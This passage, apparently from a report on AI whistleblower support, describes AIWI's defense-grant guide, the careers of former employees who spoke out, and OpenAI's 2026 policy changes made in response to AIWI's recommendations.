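AIWI's guide to defense grants gives examples of people whose careers continued after they spoke out. Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, was working at Anthropic. Shane Jones, who warned publicly about harmful pictures from Microsoft's image generator, had kept his job at Microsoft. The guide doesn't credit any of these outcomes to help from a support fund.

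AIWI's clearest success may be in influencing company policies. OpenAI's 2026 policy revision fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said the revision was already underway when it received the recommendations, so it might have made some of these changes anyway.

No public study appears to compare AI whistleblowers who had this kind of support with those who didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult because the people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to get a lawyer. The support groups could still publish how many people asked for help, how many they accepted, how long grants took to arrive and how many clients had work a year later. AIWI already asks AI companies to publish similar figures about their own reporting systems. Because there are so few AI cases, the groups might have to combine several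 years of results to keep employers from recognizing clients.
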